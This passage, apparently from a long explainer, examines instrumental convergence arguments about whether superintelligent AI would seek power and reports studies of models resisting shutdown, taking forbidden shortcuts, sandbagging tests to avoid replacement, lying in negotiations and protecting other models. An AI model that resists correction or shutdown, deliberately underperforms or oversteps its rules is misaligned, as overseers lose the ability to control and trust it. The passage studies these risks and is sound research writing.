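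Real AIs are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that a similar result holds for suboptimal agents that are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing an agent's goal can redirect its behaviour from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose Pac-Man is content with any ending worth at least 3 and picks among those at random. Two of the six assignments then make him certain to go right, and the other four give him an even chance of going either way. None makes him more likely to go left than right. If Pac-Man ran into the ghost whatever he wanted, we couldn't predict his behaviour by counting his possible goals.

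An agent also has to be competent to be retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects items such as keys and swords. A learning algorithm called DQN was so bad at exploring that it never learned to leave the first room, so rewarding it for a sword in another room didn't change its behavior. A better explorer stays in the first room if the key there is worth more than the sword and leaves if the sword is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be easier to retarget. This seems plausible for a superintelligence, which would be good at finding ways to achieve whatever goal it had.

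### Gallow's three biases

Gallow asks which acts a superintelligence with random desires would be more likely to choose than if it picked at random. He finds three such biases, but only one favors anything on Bostrom's list of convergent goals.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose an agent has three possible acts. Two each lead with certainty to a particular world, and the third leads to one of two other worlds on the toss of a coin. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, and averages tend to be less extreme than single values, so it is less likely than either certain act to be the best or the worst. If the values follow a bell curve, the agent chooses the coin toss about 30 per cent of the time and each certain act about 35 per cent of the time.

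This is compatible with even odds between any two of the acts. Every set of desires is as likely as its reverse, so an act is as likely to rank last as first. But it can still rank in the middle more often than the others do, as the coin toss does.

Gallow's Proposition 5 also limits the bias. In a one-off choice among *n* acts, each act has a probability of at least (1/2)^(*n* − 1), provided that the agent might care about which act it performs as well as what follows. This minimum is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's desires can't be nearly certain which of three fixed acts it will choose.

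**Keeping its desires.** Suppose an agent will later choose between a red box and a blue box. Until then, it can keep its present desires or adopt new ones that will make it choose red. It might also care whether its desires change, so red with its old desires and red with its new ones count as different outcomes. If it keeps its desires, it can have whichever box it prefers. If it changes them, it will end up with red and new desires. This is another choice between two options and one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the probability that it keeps its desires is 2/3.

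**Having more choices later.** Gallow imagines a game that offers an agent a different prize each day. The agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and it must eventually take one, it has ten possible plans, and nine of them involve waiting on the first day. If each plan is equally likely to be its favourite, an agent that picks a complete plan and sticks to it will wait with probability 9/10. An agent that decides afresh each day will usually wait too, because the first prize is unlikely to be the one it likes best.

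Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent that improved its own thinking might even leave more to chance, because it couldn't foresee what its improved self would choose.

He uses Russian roulette to illustrate the difference between wanting choices and wanting to survive. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, while many plans begin with a round of roulette. An agent that picks a complete plan is therefore much more likely to play, other things being equal.

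Gallow is right that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival, but this example depends on how much detail the agent can care about. Suppose it cares only about whether it lives or dies and is equally likely to prefer either. Then half of all such agents take the safe option and half keep playing until they die. To make playing much more likely, the agent must care separately about surviving no rounds, one round, two rounds and so on, and these preferences must be independent. Commenters on an online draft of Gallow's paper objected to this assumption because they thought an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly.

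### Whole plans and first steps

Another reader of the draft argued that Proposition 3 doesn't count against instrumental convergence at all. When an agent has a long series of decisions to make, the proposition compares complete plans. But people who expect an AI to improve its technology are predicting an early step, which might be part of many different plans.

An imaginary agent has a million turns to alter a long list of numbers describing the world. It can make a small change every turn, or spend the first turn on better technology and make changes ten times as large afterwards. Given any plan that starts with the technology and any plan that doesn't, an agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either. Even so, the *best* plan for most such agents could start with the technology, because it would let them alter the numbers almost ten times as much in total.

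Gallow replied that there may be two opposite biases. More plans may begin with the technology, which makes that step likelier, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that neither had to arise, because the agent could know exactly what each change would do, and the technology could make its changes larger without giving it more actions to choose from. The reader argued that the technology would still be more useful to most agents, but allowed that this depended somewhat on how we assign probabilities to their desires.

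The six rankings support the reader's main point. That example has three complete plans: take A, wait and take B, or wait and take C. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to rank above the other, but the agent still waits with probability 2/3. So even odds between plans don't imply even odds between first steps. Gallow's own results about keeping desires and having more choices also illustrate this.

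It doesn't follow that agents will usually seek technology or resources. The reader described a world where better technology takes one turn out of a million. If it took 950,000 turns, the agent would have only 50,000 left. Even if the technology made each change ten times as large, the changes would add up to half of what the agent could have done without it. As with Gallow's billion dollars, whether the technology is worth pursuing depends on what the agent must give up to get it.

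### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney takes a more general approach. He assumes that an agent wants to maximise expected utility and that there are a finite number of possible final outcomes, at least three of them. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1. He calls the agent *random* if the observer's beliefs about these utilities meet three conditions:

- Permuting the utilities makes no difference to their probability, so the observer doesn't favour any particular outcome.
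- The observer doesn't rule out any range of utilities in advance.
- The probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero, since such an agent would have no real goal.

If two options have the same expected utility, the agent picks one at random. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the value of one outcome is independent of the value of another.

Tarsney then defines power by what an agent can bring about. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and an agent's position gives it access to a certain set of lotteries. The agent has more power if that set is larger, but one set can be larger than another in several ways. Propositions 1 to 4 each concern one of these ways.

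| | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposition 1 | Every lottery available in the weaker position, and at least one more | Is more likely than not to choose the stronger position |
| Proposition 2 | Every lottery available in the weaker position, with room to improve on each in every direction | Chooses the stronger position with probability 1 |
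| Proposition 3 | As in Proposition 1, but only after we swap the names of some outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the stronger position as the weaker one |
| Proposition 4 | As in Proposition 2, but only after we swap the names of some outcomes | Is more likely than not to choose the stronger position |

Survival usually fits the description in Proposition 1. A dead agent can't affect anything. If a living agent could get the same results by doing nothing, staying alive removes none of its options and usually adds some. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Some agents will gain nothing from the extra options, so the probability of choosing the stronger position is above a half but less than 1.

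Proposition 2 gives the strongest prediction. Suppose an agent in the weaker position must accept a lottery that gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. In the stronger position it can pick any one outcome and raise its probability to 1/2, leaving the other two with 1/4 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes prefers the stronger position, since it can make its favourite outcome more likely. Reversing its preferences changes which outcome it picks but not which position it wants. No pair of opposite preferences cancels here, whereas two of the three pairs did in the example of the six rankings. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work like this when they help an agent achieve whatever it wants, though he admits that this is an idealisation.

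Proposition 3 shows why it isn't enough to count options. Suppose an agent can go up and get outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries:

- probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3
- probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for the same outcomes

Going down offers more choice, and if we swap the names of outcomes 1 and 2, its lotteries include the one available by going up. But outcome 3 has a probability of 1/6 whatever the agent does, so only the agent's preference between outcomes 1 and 2 matters. It goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down. The extra option doesn't change this because it never helps an agent that prefers outcome 1.

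Gallow objected that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. If power means an ability that requires giving up nothing, then it is worth having, but so are birthday candles on the same terms. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is stronger in the sense of Proposition 2. The result doesn't determine how large a risk, because that depends on how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely fit his first two definitions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

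### Easy to please and hard to please

According to Tarsney's Proposition 5, no single scale of power can rank every position so that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher of two.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two devices. The eliminator rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/9. The booster raises one outcome of the agent's choice to a probability of 3/12 and gives each of the other nine 1/12.

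An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It chooses the eliminator, which rules out the bad outcome and gives an expected utility of 1. The booster would leave a 1/12 chance of the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It chooses the booster, which gives an expected utility of 1/4, compared with 1/9 for the eliminator.

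An observer who knows nothing about which outcomes an agent prefers might believe that nearly all agents are easy to please, or that nearly all are hard to please. Both beliefs fit Tarsney's definition of a random agent, but they lead to opposite predictions about which of the two devices the agent will choose. To predict the choice, the observer needs to know something about the process that gave the agent its goals.

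These two kinds of agent can also be exact opposites. If an easy-to-please agent's one bad outcome is a hard-to-please agent's one good outcome, replacing each utility *u* with 1 − *u* turns either agent into the other. Permuting utilities can reverse the order of an agent's preferences, as it did with 10, 5 and 0, but it can't turn one of these agents into the other, because rearranging one 1 and nine 0s never produces nine 1s. An observer who thinks these opposite kinds of agent are equally likely, and rules out any others, can't predict which device the agent will choose.

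### Predicting the step without knowing the goal

Even when convergence yields a good prediction, it doesn't make one goal more probable than its opposite. Suppose an observer sees an agent choose act 2, which lets it pick B or C later. This rules out the two rankings that put A first. Two of the remaining four put B first and two put C first, so the observer still can't tell which the agent will pick. If every possible agent would have taken the same step, as in Tarsney's Proposition 2, seeing the agent take it rules out nothing.

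The same is true of goals that concern people. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish and one that wanted them to suffer might both try to avoid an early shutdown, since either could do more while it was running. If both were equally likely to try, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the behaviour would not favour one goal over the other. The prediction that an AI would try to avoid shutdown is therefore compatible with any odds that it is friendly rather than hostile.

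This reply to the symmetry objection doesn't work for a good god and an evil god, because an agent needs means only when it can't already get what it wants. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can't improve its position, because it already has access to every lottery over outcomes. An all-powerful god would have absolute power from the start. Whether good or evil, it would have no reason to gather resources, protect itself or develop better tools, so an observer couldn't predict any means that the two gods would share.

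Law's two gods both give people free will, which even an all-powerful god would have to do if it wanted people to deserve credit or blame. But we can predict this only by assuming that the gods want people to deserve credit or blame. An evil god that only wanted people to be in pain might not give them free will. When an agent's power is limited, we can sometimes predict a step it will take without any such assumption about what it wants.

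## Would most superintelligences seek power over people?

A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish and one that wanted them to suffer could both use more power. People who fear a takeover expect something stronger, that an AI would take so much power that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Thorstad divides the route to that conclusion into three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
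- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

### From useful to catastrophic

Gallow's billion-dollar example shows why Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit. Something useful may not be worth what it takes to get, or may be too risky to pursue. Thorstad adds that agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

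In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc gives the example of a father who needs some resources to look after his children. It doesn't follow that more power is always worth having, however much he already has. Svarc argues that anyone who predicts disaster from instrumental convergence has to defend the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be the AI's best option even if doing so destroyed humanity.

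Some simple arithmetic shows what that involves. Suppose an AI can carry on as it is, which is worth *w* to it on a scale from 0 to 1, or try to take control. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Success is worth *s* and failure is worth 0. The AI does better by trying if

*q* × *s* > *w*.

If *w* is 0.3 and *s* is 1, the AI should attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 30 per cent. With *s* still at 1, an AI that is already getting most of what it wants, with *w* at 0.9, needs a chance above 90 per cent. If an AI dislikes what a takeover would do to people, *s* is lower. If *s* is 0.25 and *w* is 0.3, the AI wouldn't try even if it were certain to succeed. Goal Realization implies only that power would raise many agents' chances of getting what they want. Reaching Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires estimates of *w*, *s* and the chance of success.

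### Near-absolute power and many rivals

Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such an agent could get its favourite outcome, so we know *s* is close to 1 without knowing its goal. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has very large downsides.

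He expects much weaker predictions if AIs live among many rivals, as people do now. Even the most powerful person can't hope for absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Suppose rivals reduce the value of success to 0.5. An AI with *w* at 0.3 then needs a chance of success above 60 per cent to prefer seeking power, and the rivals also make success less likely. So the prediction depends on how far ahead of everyone else an AI is, as well as on what it wants.

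An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power, whatever its consequences, just as some people refuse to lie even when lying would benefit them. Tarsney accepts that we therefore can't be certain that any agent will seek power. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, he finds it natural to suppose that an aversion to seeking power is as likely as an attraction to it. For example, if three agents would each gain 1 unit from power, but one dislikes seeking it by 2 units, one is indifferent and one enjoys it by 2 units, their totals are −1, 1 and 3. Two of the three would seek power, because the aversion and attraction cancel on average and leave the 1 unit that power provides.

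### From avoiding shutdown to ruling people

Turner and colleagues proved that agents with most reward functions, in their sense of "most", would avoid shutdown. They also conjectured, without much argument, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad calls this *premise shifting*. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't turn off an AI that was trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to. He also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

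A defender can answer that people would be the ones to switch the AI off. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls their ability to stop or change an AI a *veto*. An AI with a settled goal expects to achieve less of it if people might use their veto, so it has a reason to make them less likely to do so. Avoiding shutdown can therefore involve seeking power over people, even if the AI doesn't dislike them.

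This incentive doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe, because an AI could make people less likely to stop it by obeying them, becoming indispensable or influencing their decisions, as well as by removing them. Clark says the AI would choose by comparing what it would have to give up for each option, and concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction. The defender still needs estimates like those for *q*, *s* and *w*.

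### Dreamland

In the earlier example of the hall with two rooms, being switched off was one of four states where the agent could stay forever. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless inside the machine, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland has 97 states, the agent has 100 places to stay, and the best one is in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the permutations. The method used to predict that most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that nearly all of them will stay in Dreamland counting sheep. Thorstad argues that if this new prediction is right, we can remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states was also a poor way to predict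 behaviour around shutdown.

The second option is better, but it requires explaining why the states outside Dreamland differ in a way that the states inside don't. An AI that cares only about the outside world would see all of Dreamland as a single outcome, no more attractive than being switched off, because the outside world goes on in exactly the same way whichever flock of sheep the AI counts. By staying out, it can bring about many outcomes that it might value differently.

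This preserves the prediction about shutdown, but only for agents that care about the outside world. Companies have a motive to build such agents, because they want AIs to run laboratories and businesses. An AI that cared only about its own internal states might go into Dreamland willingly. So Thorstad is right that we can't settle the question by counting states unless we also assume which differences matter to the agent.

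### Do reshuffled goals matter?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that permuting an agent's rewards provides little evidence of what the agent will actually do. His example is his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

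But permutations can also represent what an observer doesn't know. Someone who knew nothing about Thorstad or about human beings would have no reason to expect him to help the old lady rather than rob her. We expect him to help because we know a lot about how people grow up. The objection is therefore stronger the more we know about how an agent got its values. One way to use such knowledge is to count only the goals compatible with an agent's training. Clark describes work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who do this and argue that an agent with such a goal will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

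Alexander Turner, the lead author of the shutdown theorem, now also stresses how an AI makes its choices. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner (2026) criticises the view that the danger lies in the plans themselves. On that view, most plans that would achieve something extremely hard, such as a fast-running computer emulation of a human brain, would also kill everyone. Turner replies that an AI need not pick at random among the plans that would succeed. An AI that refuses to lie or hurt people would reject many of them, and so would fail more often. Turner calls this lost chance of success the *alignment tax*. Facts about the world determine how large the tax is, but whether an AI accepts that loss depends on how it chooses.

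A commenter answered with an example from physics. When a door closes between two equal containers of gas, very close to half the particles end up on each side. A device that tracked the particles could in principle produce a lopsided split, but in practice the split is nearly even because almost all possible arrangements are. The commenter suggested that safe plans might be as rare as lopsided arrangements, but didn't claim to know that they are. The comparison would fail if developers could build an AI that reliably looked for safe plans, because nothing steers ordinary gas particles toward lopsided arrangements.

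### When one agent's power costs others theirs

Having power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any of them asked for a different topping, the others would agree, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Power becomes at least partly *rivalrous* when agents want different things and won't give way, because one of them can then be sure of getting a topping only if the others can't prevent it.

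A superintelligence would be in this position if people might try to stop it, which could happen even if its goal were good. Clark imagines an AI that wants to maximise human welfare. It may have a reason to manage the few people who could switch it off, though it has no reason to exterminate people. Suppose a thousand people have that authority in a world of eight billion, and everyone's welfare counts equally. Manipulating the thousand might make their lives worse, but they account for only one eight-millionth of the total. Total welfare would still rise if avoiding their interference increased it by more than that.

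An AI that wanted people to suffer would have the same reason to manipulate the same thousand people. If both AIs succeeded, one might use its freedom to cure diseases and the other to spread them. (People would have lost the power to decide in either case, which many would count as a harm in itself.)

Clark's calculation assumes that the AI sees no value in being corrected. Good and hostile AIs both have a reason to resist being stopped when their goals are settled, but they may respond in opposite ways when they are uncertain. If a good AI is unsure what would benefit people, an attempt to stop it is evidence that it is making a mistake, so it has a reason to yield. For a hostile AI that is unsure what would harm people most, the same attempt would suggest that it was on the right track, which would be a reason to continue.

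### Why indifference could be enough

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to care about many strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping today's humans happy, alive and free. Some of its preferences would probably be open-ended, so it could always use more resources to satisfy them. People use some of those resources, and they might shut the AI down, rewrite it or build a rival superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the AI to hate people, but it would have reasons to take resources and remove people's ability to interfere, and no reason to avoid hurting them in the process.

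This argument avoids the usual problem of opposite hypotheses cancelling out. A sceptic can offset the possibility of a friendly AI with that of a hostile one, but reversing an indifferent AI's goals only produces another indifferent AI.

Suppose, as before, that the chances are 1 per cent for a friendly superintelligence, 1 per cent for a hostile one and 98 per cent for an indifferent one. Suppose also that a hostile one would certainly cause a catastrophe and a friendly one certainly wouldn't. If *r* is the probability that an indifferent one would, the overall probability is

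0.01 + 0.98 × *r*.

This is 50 per cent if *r* is 0.5 and about 2 per cent if *r* is 0.01. It depends almost entirely on *r*, and very little on the even odds between friendly and hostile.

An indifferent AI seems more likely to make the Earth worse for us by accident than better, so the sceptic probably can't argue that its side effects cancel out. People already have the breathable air, food and narrow range of temperatures they need, and a large change made for unrelated reasons would be much more likely to spoil these conditions than to improve them. The symmetry does hold for an AI that has no use for the Earth and no reason to fear people, because it wouldn't have much effect on them either way.

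Yudkowsky and Soares write that these means serve "almost any goal". The word "almost" is there because an AI could in principle care deeply about people. It might also care about them a little. Thorstad points out that a misaligned AI may not be dangerous. One that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity to achieve that goal. The danger comes from an AI that treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or has some other goal whose value can grow until it outweighs everything else.

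Svarc suggests that more capable agents may have more varied goals, which could include deferring to people, avoiding violent conflict or respecting certain procedures. An AI with more goals is more likely to have at least one that is open-ended, but also more likely to have at least one that restrains it. A weak restraint would protect people only if sparing them barely hindered the AI's other goals. An AI that could use the resources of other stars would lose little by leaving people the Earth, so even slight concern for them might then be enough. Sparing people would be riskier for the AI earlier on, when they could still stop it.

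Rival AIs might not protect people either. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a world where several superintelligences keep each other in check. They would have agreed to share the resources they could reach, and they would not want people to create newcomers who demanded a share. Tarsney's point about rivals may therefore make it harder to predict how the AIs would treat each other, but people may not be much safer.

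### How instructions affect shutdown resistance

Nobody can test these arguments on a superintelligence, but researchers can check whether current language models resist shutdown or break rules when doing so would help them. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published that July, describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request problems one at a time, and partway through it received a warning that its next request would shut it down. The researchers varied its instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

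| What the instructions included | Runs in which the model complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| The maths task, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice of a possible shutdown, and an order to comply | 84% |
| A statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The strict measure counted even an attempt to save answers before shutdown as a failure to comply. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time with both of the clearest versions, and all three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate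 it.

Commenters disagreed about what this implied for instrumental convergence. One argued that the models had reasoned as the theory predicts, because shutdown would have stopped them from finishing, but had given explicit instructions more weight. Another called this narrow convergence, in which a model stays on to complete its present task, and saw no evidence that models have a general tendency to preserve themselves. Narrow convergence shows that opposite tasks can give a model the same reason to avoid an interruption. But avoiding an interruption is very different from trying to rule people if the model lets them switch it off as soon as it has finished.

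Prompts can also push models towards resistance. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), another Google DeepMind team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once they removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, whose team had observed models protecting *other* models from shutdown, told the magazine that her experiments hadn't used such language. That makes it a poor explanation for her results.

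### Breaking rules to finish a job

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving another team's funds without approval or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs.

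The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When they blocked the official procedure, so that a model could finish only by taking the shortcut, the rate rose from 2 to 18 per cent. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In versions that permitted the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 points lower when the shortcut was useless. In a small follow-up with the official procedure blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the rules or an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18.

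These results support Goal Pursuit on a small scale, because the models broke rules more often when doing so helped them. They also fit Gallow's warning against assuming that an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it, since the shortcut was useful in most runs and the models usually didn't take it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users.

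### Interrupting models at work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The models could check whether the request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, and gave unfinished work as their reason.

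The researchers had also run both sets of tasks without giving the models a way to check the request. Non-compliance was higher in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and task set. Claude Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks was 23 per cent instead of zero. But ignoring a request of unknown origin can be sensible. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one.

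The wording of a request also mattered. Without the check, models on the command-line tasks ignored 31 per cent of requests when told to stop because they had nearly used up their computing budget, but only 3 per cent when told that a human overseer had ordered a halt. Some models treated a budget warning as a deadline. Kimi K3 responded to one by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

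### Whom does a model protect?

Rates are much higher when researchers deliberately put models under pressure. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person left the model a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or hand its work to a replacement. Every scenario included at least seven of eight pressures that might encourage self-preservation, such as permanent deletion or a lack of oversight. The models showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of runs, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

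That figure covers a wide range of behaviour, from protesting and then complying to blocking the outcome altogether. It even includes handing the decision back to the person, which can be reasonable, but in 70 per cent of these cases the step the person needed never happened. Replacing the threat of deletion with a milder restriction cut the rate at which models blocked the outcome from 24 to 12 per cent. This conflicts with Google DeepMind's finding that news of a replacement made no difference, though in that experiment the instructions clearly put shutdown first.

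Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differed in who would be harmed. Models deliberately gave wrong answers on a short test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their own replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not. Concern for others could also produce resistance. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

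So a model may resist deletion for its own sake or for the sake of a clinic's patients, and we can't tell which from the resistance alone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and calls their evidence weakly positive. The studies couldn't distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to how the researchers built the scenarios. Both used sudden crises, and neither tested whether a model would hide its abilities or gather resources over a long period, which is closer to what people fear from a superintelligence.

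## What does training tell us about the goals an AI will have?

When a model's behaviour doesn't reveal its goals, we can still ask where they came from. If we know only that a stranger's first language is Finnish or Hungarian, we have no reason to favour either. Once we learn that she grew up in Budapest, we can be almost sure it is Hungarian, even without hearing her speak. An AI's goals come from the text it learned from, the behaviour its developers rewarded and companies' choices about which models to sell. These influences give us reason to expect one goal rather than its opposite if they were more likely to produce the first.

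### Which way does each influence push?

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, a network learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. In *post-training*, developers reward it for answering as a good assistant would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pre-training teaches the network to imitate a huge range of characters, because predicting what people will write requires some model of what they believe and want. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant.

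If they are right, an AI that learns from human text is much more likely to have goals that people have or write about than if its goals were picked at random from a long list of possible ones. Hardly anyone writes about wanting to count the sand on Boracay, so an AI is unlikely to learn that goal. But people write about villains as well as decent characters, and some of the villains are AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal, and think the network took it from stories about AI. So human text makes indifferent AIs less likely and both friendly and hostile ones more likely. It probably raises the chance of friendly ones more, because most people don't want widespread misery, although villains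 are more common in stories than in life.

*Reward mis-specification* happens when developers reward something other than what they intended. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an AI learns a goal that works during training but generalises poorly to new situations. One agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

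Neither agent did the opposite of what its developers wanted. An agent with the opposite goal would have dried out the tomatoes or kept the chests shut, and earned very little reward, unless it was hiding its aims. Both kinds of mistake therefore make goals near the intended one more likely, including many that take no account of people. A misplaced minus sign could train an agent to pursue the exact opposite goal, but developers would probably notice quickly.

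Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will lead to catastrophe, because many of the examples involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model understood the limits of the instruction, but it is weaker evidence of what training would lead it to do. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, although they still gave acceptable answers to the researchers' main set of test questions.

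Companies also select models that customers will pay for, which makes them much less likely to choose an AI that openly wants to hurt people. But an AI can be useful to a buyer without caring about anyone. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch personalities until it found one the user liked. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its personalities wanted to.

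### Goals in plain sentences

Developers may be able to avoid some of these problems by writing an AI's goals down. A *language agent* is a program that stores its goals in ordinary sentences and repeatedly calls on a language model to plan and act. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents ease the problems of reward mis-specification, goal misgeneralisation and understanding what an AI is doing. A developer who can write "water the tomatoes" doesn't need to find a reward that captures the idea or hope that training instils it, and anyone can read the agent's plans. They thought the rise of language agents should cut by about a factor of ten the estimated risk of a misalignment catastrophe if people build human-level AI.

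Someone can write a bad goal as easily as a good one. Yum objects that AIs that are easier to align are also easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini replies that the original claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI. Written goals therefore make friendly AIs more likely only to the extent that the people writing them want friendly AIs.

A stronger reply is that a language model has to interpret the sentences, and training may have given that model goals that nobody wrote down. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could drop the role. They also discuss the opposite view, that the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own. They are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the assistant character explains.

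An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows why the question is hard. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and had the model continue the user's words. The model gave a probability of 88 per cent to the side that would select the dice problem and 1 per cent to the other. Before post-training, the network typically gave the two sides close to equal probabilities across many versions of the test. An assistant has no say in how a user's coin lands, so its preferences had somehow affected text outside its own part. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles which view is right.

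Companies might also get better results by training the agent directly. A commenter on the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked whether language agents would be too slow to compete. The more training shapes an agent's behaviour, the less reassurance we can take from its written goals.

### Insecure code and enslaving humanity

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case in which training changed a model far more than the training examples suggested. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw.

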